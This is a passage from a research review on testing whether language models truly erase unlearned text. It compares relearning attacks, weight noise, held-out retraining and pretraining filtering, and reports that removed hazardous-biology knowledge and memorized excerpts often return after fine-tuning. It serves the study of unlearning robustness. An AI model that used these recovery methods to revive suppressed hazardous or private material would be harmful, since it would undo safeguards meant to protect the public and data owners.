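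Results on chat models support more than one explanation. Nasr and colleagues recovered pretraining text by fine-tuning on ordinary documents, which fits a return to pretraining conditions. But Ko and colleagues succeeded with mismatched questions and answers, which look nothing like pretraining documents. Their result suggests that weakening the chat behavior can be enough, although other parts of their method may have contributed.

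The shared-storage explanation makes the most distinctive prediction about which text should stay lost. Li and colleagues' results fit it, since fine-tuning on generated pairs brought back email addresses that followed a pattern but not random ones. However, the generated pairs lacked information about the random addresses, which explains that failure equally well.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of internal representations and Duan and colleagues' recovery of passages by random noise are compatible with all three explanations.

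The evidence is thinnest for passages that a base model once recited and then lost during further pretraining. A return to pretraining conditions cannot explain their revival, because the model never left those conditions. Failed retrieval and shared storage could explain it, but most successful revivals of long passages probably involved text that was suppressed, not lost. The experiments with invented people and artificial grammars control what a model knew and when it lost access, but they test facts and rules. No experiment described here has put a long passage through the same stages and then compared fine-tuning data that differ in form, subject and resemblance to the pretraining text.

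## Tests that separate erased, latent and suppressed text

To explain why a lost passage returns, a researcher must first establish that the model still retained some of it. Ordinary replies are not enough to establish this, so every test changes the prompt, the number of attempts, the weights or the amount of further training. Bigger changes can detect fainter traces, but they are also more likely to reteach the model the text by accident, so the stronger tests depend more on their controls.

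### Prompting and repeated sampling

The easiest test is to prompt the model for the passage repeatedly and in many different ways. If the model returns it at length, the passage is not erased, provided the prompt did not contain it and the model could not have guessed it. The test is poor at finding faint traces but good at finding suppression. Chat training was probably suppressing the passage if a chat model recites it once its conversation format breaks down, as ChatGPT did when it diverged, or if the base version recites it and the chat version does not. Fine-tuning alone cannot show that a passage was suppressed, because it revives both latent and suppressed text.

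A negative result may depend on the wording of the prompt. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods that train a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Both methods had done well on the standard benchmarks, but rephrasing the questions in simple ways, or putting five worked examples before them, could raise the models' accuracy more than tenfold.

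Even 10,000 failed attempts also rule out only probabilities above roughly 0.0003, with 95 percent confidence, under the formula that Hayes and colleagues use for repeated attempts. The latent ferry sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹², compared with about 10⁻⁴⁵ in a model that never saw it. Both are far too low for sampling to distinguish the two models.

### Loss against matched unseen text

Someone who can see the model's probabilities can compare its loss on seen passages with its loss on similar unseen ones. Wei and colleagues showed with planted passages that a lower loss on the seen ones can reveal a trace that recitation tests miss.

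The comparison is reliable only if the two sets of passages are well matched. Older text tends to have more copies and quotations online, and newer text contains names and events that the model has never encountered. Either difference could make the loss lower on the older passages than on the newer ones, even if the model has no specific memory of the older passages. Unlearning can also overshoot, leaving the model with a much lower probability for the ferry sentence than a model that was not trained on it would give. This is still a trace of the sentence, and a test for low loss alone will miss it.

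Scores built from these probabilities can be very misleading in a damaged model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used a common score that averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in each text. They measured how often a text the model was supposed to lose scored higher than one it was supposed to keep, with 50 percent meaning that the score could not tell them apart. For Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, the figure fell from 70.8 percent to 26.1 percent after aggressive unlearning, then rose to 74.5 percent after retraining on the removed text.

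The model's accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9 percent to zero and recovered to only 2.1 percent, although the score suggested that the memory had come back completely. Its accuracy on the text it was supposed to keep was just as low, because unlearning had badly damaged the model's probabilities in general. Xu and colleagues explain that probabilities for the removed text can recover faster than those for the kept text during retraining, which reopens a gap between the two sets without restoring the model's ability to produce either.

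### Noise in the weights

Adding random noise to the weights, as Duan and colleagues did, tests whether a small change is enough to make the model output a passage. If noise recovers passages the model has seen, but the same number of attempts recovers no unseen ones, the model probably already held a trace of the seen passages. Random noise cannot teach the model the text because it contains no information about any passage.

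This test is narrow, however. Two hundred random changes to a billion weights sample very few of the possible directions, and near-copies of the passage in the training data can produce the same result as memorization of the passage itself. Quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, is another small change not aimed at any passage, and earlier research found that it could undo unlearning.

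Xu and colleagues found that three small changes failed to restore models whose general performance had collapsed: quantization, adversarial prompts, and putting five examples of the removed material in the prompt. Further training restored many of the same models.

### Relearning speed

The idea behind the relearning test comes from psychology. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them later. Often he could no longer recite a list, but he relearned it faster than he had first learned it. He called the time saved "savings", and after a month it was still about a fifth of the original learning time.

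For a language model, a researcher fine-tunes on the lost passage itself and counts the steps until the model can recite it:

savings = (steps a never-trained model needs − steps the tested model needs) / steps a never-trained model needs

If a model that never saw the ferry passage needs 40 steps to learn it and the tested model needs 10, the savings are 75 percent. Only this difference in speed is evidence that the tested model kept some trace of the passage, because any model can learn to recite a short text from enough repetitions.

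Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt. The same comparison can mislead for a model, because Speicher and colleagues found with random strings that models get faster at memorizing with practice. The test therefore needs a baseline at the same stage of training, either a similar model learning the passage for the first time or the same model learning new passages of the same kind.

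Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, say the main problem with relearning tests is the lack of a reliable baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether relearning in ten steps is fast or slow. They also note that some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune, which slows relearning without removing anything.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes the missing baseline, a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten. The other models learned facts about fictitious authors and then unlearned some of them. When all the models were trained on the forgotten facts, the baseline gained the least, and models treated with three established unlearning methods recovered rapidly. The paper's own method fell in between, so even the most resistant unlearned model relearned faster than the baseline.

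A model can also relearn slowly because it is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions whose general behavior was intact regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little, which could easily be mistaken for successful removal. A relearning test should therefore also measure how well the model handles unrelated text.

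### Retraining on one part and testing the rest

Relearning speed is hard to interpret because the retraining data contains the answers. Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the lost material into two parts, retraining the unlearned model on one part, T, and testing it only on the other, V. If the facts in T give no clue to the facts in V, any above-chance accuracy on V must come from information that was already in the weights.

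Their definition of removal is strict. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterward, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they use accuracy on V as an approximation.

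They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and birthdays of invented people. The model had learned the first three in pretraining and the birthdays in a later fine-tuning. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on one format. They summarize the outcome as

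recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For material from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tried. The answers often remained recoverable even after much stronger unlearning that badly damaged the model's other abilities. For the birthdays, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easy for later training to reverse. They warn that unlearning studies may overestimate how well their methods work if they first teach the model the material.

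The recovery rate stays above zero even when no knowledge returns, because the model can still guess. Deeb and Roger measured this baseline by taking a model that had never seen the birthdays, retraining it on T and testing it on V. Its best score was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. If the original model scored close to 100 percent on the birthdays, a recovery rate of about 31 percent would mean no recovery, so results under 35 percent would indicate an almost complete loss of the knowledge. For the same reason, the 88 percent recovery rate somewhat overstates how much pretraining knowledge returned.

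They also ran a positive control, which few memory tests include, to check that the test finds knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy was then 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 percent on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 percent.

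The method needs facts that are independent of one another, so it works better for birthdays than for chapters of a novel. A held-out passage from the same book may share names, phrases and plot with the retraining data. For verbatim text, it is safer to split the material by source, so that no book or website appears in both the retraining and held-out sets.

### Relearning from loosely related text

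Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether unlearned material returns after retraining on related data that does not contain it. In one experiment, they trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then applied unlearning to the excerpt. Next they fine-tuned the model on general facts about the series' main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing no text from the excerpt. The model then completed passages from the excerpt much more closely than it had after unlearning, in some cases word for word.

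The published scores cover 15 prompts and compare the model after memorization, after unlearning and after relearning. They do not include a model that had never memorized the excerpt, so part of the average gain could come from the model writing more like the Harry Potter books in general. The word-for-word completions are harder to explain that way.

A smaller experiment tested why fine-tuning on loosely related text can bring back unlearned text. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, although the new data never contained the pair. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists,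 in 23 percent of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred only once. Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning lowers the probability of each token without removing the associations between tokens.

After retraining on English text ending in "Anthony", the model always recovered the pair. It recovered the pair in 20 percent of tests after retraining on a list of women's names, in 9 percent after gibberish or Japanese text ending in "Anthony", and never without retraining. Even meaningless text could therefore cause some recovery, though related text caused much more.

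Doshi and Stickland likewise found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore what their two methods had removed. One of those methods, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. When Hu and colleagues attacked a model unlearned with RMU, it easily regained the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences again. Researchers who tested only one format would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

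### When unlearning seems to hold

Xu and colleagues sorted the outcomes of unlearning by whether retraining reverses the forgetting and whether the model's other abilities suffer. In one run, they made 100 successive removal requests to Yi-6B at a low learning rate. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 16.8 percent on the removed text and from 65.5 to 14.4 percent on other text. Retraining on the removed text brought the two scores back to 80.8 and 65.2 percent.

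The return of the removed text is weak evidence that a trace remained, since the model had just trained on it again. The other text was not in the retraining data, so its recovery shows that much of the apparent damage was only a failure of access. Neither score recovered in the aggressive run described earlier, which used ten times the learning rate and had destroyed the model's abilities along with the target.

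Developers want a model to lose the target text permanently and lose nothing else. Xu and colleagues saw this only when they used a method that changes selected influential weights and restricted what they retrained on. In one such run, accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and recovered only to 31.5 after training on unrelated data, while accuracy on other text fell from 65.5 to 51.4. They call this seemingly irreversible, and the qualifier is necessary because the retraining in this run did not include any of the removed text. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of that text had been enough to restore performance.

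Newer methods do better against attacks that use relevant data. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that, after a relearning attack, models unlearned with its method gave the correct answers to hazardous-biology questions a probability of 3.8 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for the original model and 14.8 percent for a model unlearned with an established method. The gap was smaller when the models had to write the answers themselves. They recovered 16.9 percent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 28.3 percent for the original model. Any fluent answer will share some words with the reference, so telling how much of the 16.9 percent is memory requires the score of a model that never learned the material.

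*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearned models with one trained only on the text to be kept. Its results depended on the attack. Retraining on a mixture of removed and retained text recovered the most, while most other mixtures recovered little, and the ranking of the unlearning methods was less stable under the weaker attacks. A researcher who tries only one weak attack may therefore miss text that is still there and rank the methods wrongly.

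### A model that never had the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material before pretraining instead of afterward. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two entries from a list of hazardous-biology terms. Their stricter filter discarded about 8 percent of the documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of the remaining text, and a matching model on unfiltered data.

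"Deep Ignorance" filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models that had trained on everything and received safeguards afterward. A filtered model can learn the material only from the new papers, so its slow progress shows how fast a model learns without savings from earlier training.

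Fine-tuning on harmless data is an even more useful test of whether text is latent. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but models that had learned the material and then received safeguards quickly lost that protection. Unrelated training can uncover knowledge a model already has, but it cannot supply facts missing from both the original training data and the new data.

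The filtered models are an imperfect reference because the filter worked by topic and may have missed some relevant documents, and because the tests measured knowledge of facts, not recitation. Scores can also rise without any knowledge of those facts. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores often went up. They suspect the documents taught the models to recognize what a plausible answer looks like.

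### Text a model can complete without having seen it

Several of these tests rely on the assumption that a model cannot recite text it never trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed how often this assumption fails for short passages. They pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and collected about 150,000 sequences whose last 25 tokens it could reproduce exactly when prompted with the first 25. They then deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

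When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the sequences from the data, the new model still completed about 40 percent of them. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the share fell to about 1 percent. Every still-completed sequence they picked for a closer search had near-copies in the data. The sequences the model still completed under the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

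In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens, such as an excerpt from a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. The altered copies shared no long runs of tokens with the original, but after fine-tuning on them, a model with only 500 million weights could complete the original word for word. A researcher who checks retraining data only for exact overlap with the held-out passages could therefore teach the model those passages without noticing.

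#### Prior-aware scoring

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a cheaper check than retraining. A continuation can be probable simply because it is common. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well write "John Doe" without remembering any particular document. They therefore ask how probable the same suffix s is after other, randomly chosen openings q₁ to q_c from the training data:

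score = P(s | p) / P(s), with P(s) ≈ (1/c) × Σ P(s | qᵢ)

A passage counts as memorized if its probability after the true prefix and its score each exceed a set threshold. In tests of Llama and OPT models, each using 5,000 random openings, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that ordinary tests would call memorized were common text. Even among 50-token sequences chosen because each occurs exactly once in the training data, about 40 percent failed this criterion.

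To validate the score, they retrained a small model 50 times, each time leaving out one passage, and measured how much worse it then predicted that passage. The score correlated fairly well with this measure (0.71). The test was small, covering only 50 passages and a model with 124 million weights, and they regard the score as a way to rank passages, not as a calibrated replacement for retraining.

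Prior-aware scoring compares the true prefix with random ones, so it identifies text that is common everywhere but not text that follows predictably from its own beginning. After "one, two, three, four", the continuation "five, six, seven, eight" scores very high but requires no memory of a document. The score also cannot find latent text. For 50-token suffixes, it applies only to passages with a probability above 0.0001, and the latent ferry sentence is far below that. It is therefore useful for checking passages that have already resurfaced. Tiwari and colleagues tested only base models because, they say, chat training changes a model's behavior in ways that could bias the estimate.

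### A worked example

Suppose a base model once recited 200 passages and now recites none of them (all the numbers here are invented). A researcher fine-tunes it on 120 of the passages and holds back the other 80. The researcher also collects 80 passages published after the model's training data ended, matched to the held-out ones in length, genre and difficulty. This is the kind of negative control that Cooper called for in the study of novels. After fine-tuning, the model completes 24 of the 80 passages it had seen and 2 of the 80 it had not:

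24/80 − 2/80 = 30% − 2.5% = 27.5 percentage points

The 2 unseen passages show how much fine-tuning achieves through guesswork and stock phrases alone. The researcher attributes the remaining 27.5 points, or about 22 of the 24 passages, to earlier exposure. The result does not show which two passages are the exceptions.

With samples this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 38 points, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain. The interval also assumes that the passages are independent. If most of the 24 come from one website, the result reflects that website more than rare text in general. If the researcher tried twenty fine-tuning recipes and reported the one that recovered the most seen passages, the unseen passages also need to be scored on the best of those twenty for them.

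#### What a twin model adds

The unseen passages are different texts from the held-out ones, so the two sets can't be matched perfectly. A twin model avoids this problem. The researcher trains a second model on the same data in the same order, leaving out only the 80 held-out passages, and then fine-tunes it on the same 120. The researcher then tests both models on the held-out passages, which were only in the first model's training data.

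If the twin completes 2 of the 80, the estimate of 27.5 points stands. If it completes 14, exposure to the passages themselves would explain only 10 of the 24 completions, or 12.5 points. The other 14 might come from near-copies elsewhere in the data or from similarities between the two sets of passages.

The researcher has to decide which text to leave out of the twin's training data. Leaving out only exact copies of the passages measures the effect of those documents, while leaving out near-copies as well measures the effect of everything in the data that resembles the passages. The second measurement is closer to what someone who asks for the deletion of a private record wants to know. The gap between 40 percent and 1 percent in the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter.

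A full twin doubles the cost of pretraining, which makes it too expensive for the largest models. Huang, Yang and Potts reduced the cost by starting both copies from a late checkpoint, but that works only for text the researchers insert themselves. Speck and Shepard found that changing a single passage can leave two training runs with quite different weights, so one twin might recite a few more or fewer passages by chance, which makes several small twins better than one.

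### What a failed test leaves open

If seen passages return and matched unseen ones do not, the weights held something about the seen passages, and further failed tests cannot overturn that result. A failed test is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method, with one dataset and one budget, found nothing. If none of the 80 held-out passages had returned, the researcher could say with 95 percent confidence that this recipe recovers fewer than about 4 percent of such passages, though another recipe might recover more.

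Deeb and Roger raise the same reservation about their own test. Retraining on T can reveal V only if both are hidden in a similar way. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the rest hidden even though they are still there. What a test finds also depends on the attacker's access. In the image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues studied, an attacker who knew the exact order of the training data found traces that attackers without that knowledge could not.

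Showing that text was erased needs several kinds of evidence. It is reasonable to conclude erasure when several strong tests fail to recover the text, the same tests recover text known to be hidden, and the model behaves like an otherwise identical model that never saw the text. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the model still works normally on other text.

| Result | Most likely state | Main alternative explanation |
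|---|---|---|
| The base version recites the passage and the chat version does not | Suppressed | The prompts differed in more than their format |
| The chat model recites the passage once its chat behavior breaks down | Suppressed | The passage is stock text, or the prompt contained it |
| Prompting fails, but the loss is well below that of matched unseen text | Latent, or suppressed in a chat model | The seen passages are easier, or have near-copies |
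| Weight noise recovers seen passages but not unseen ones | Latent, or suppressed in a chat model | Near-copies in the training data |
| The model relearns the passage much faster than a never-trained twin | Latent, or suppressed in a chat model | The tested model is simply faster at memorizing |
| Fine-tuning on other passages brings back held-out seen ones but not unseen ones | Latent, or suppressed if the base version still recites them | The fine-tuning data leaked parts of the held-out passages |
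| Fine-tuning brings back seen and unseen passages equally often | No evidence of a trace | The unseen passages were easier or not truly unseen |
| The model matches a never-trained twin on every test, including relearning | Probably erased | A stronger attack would have found a trace |
| The model fails on the passage and on unrelated text | Undetermined | General damage hides any trace |
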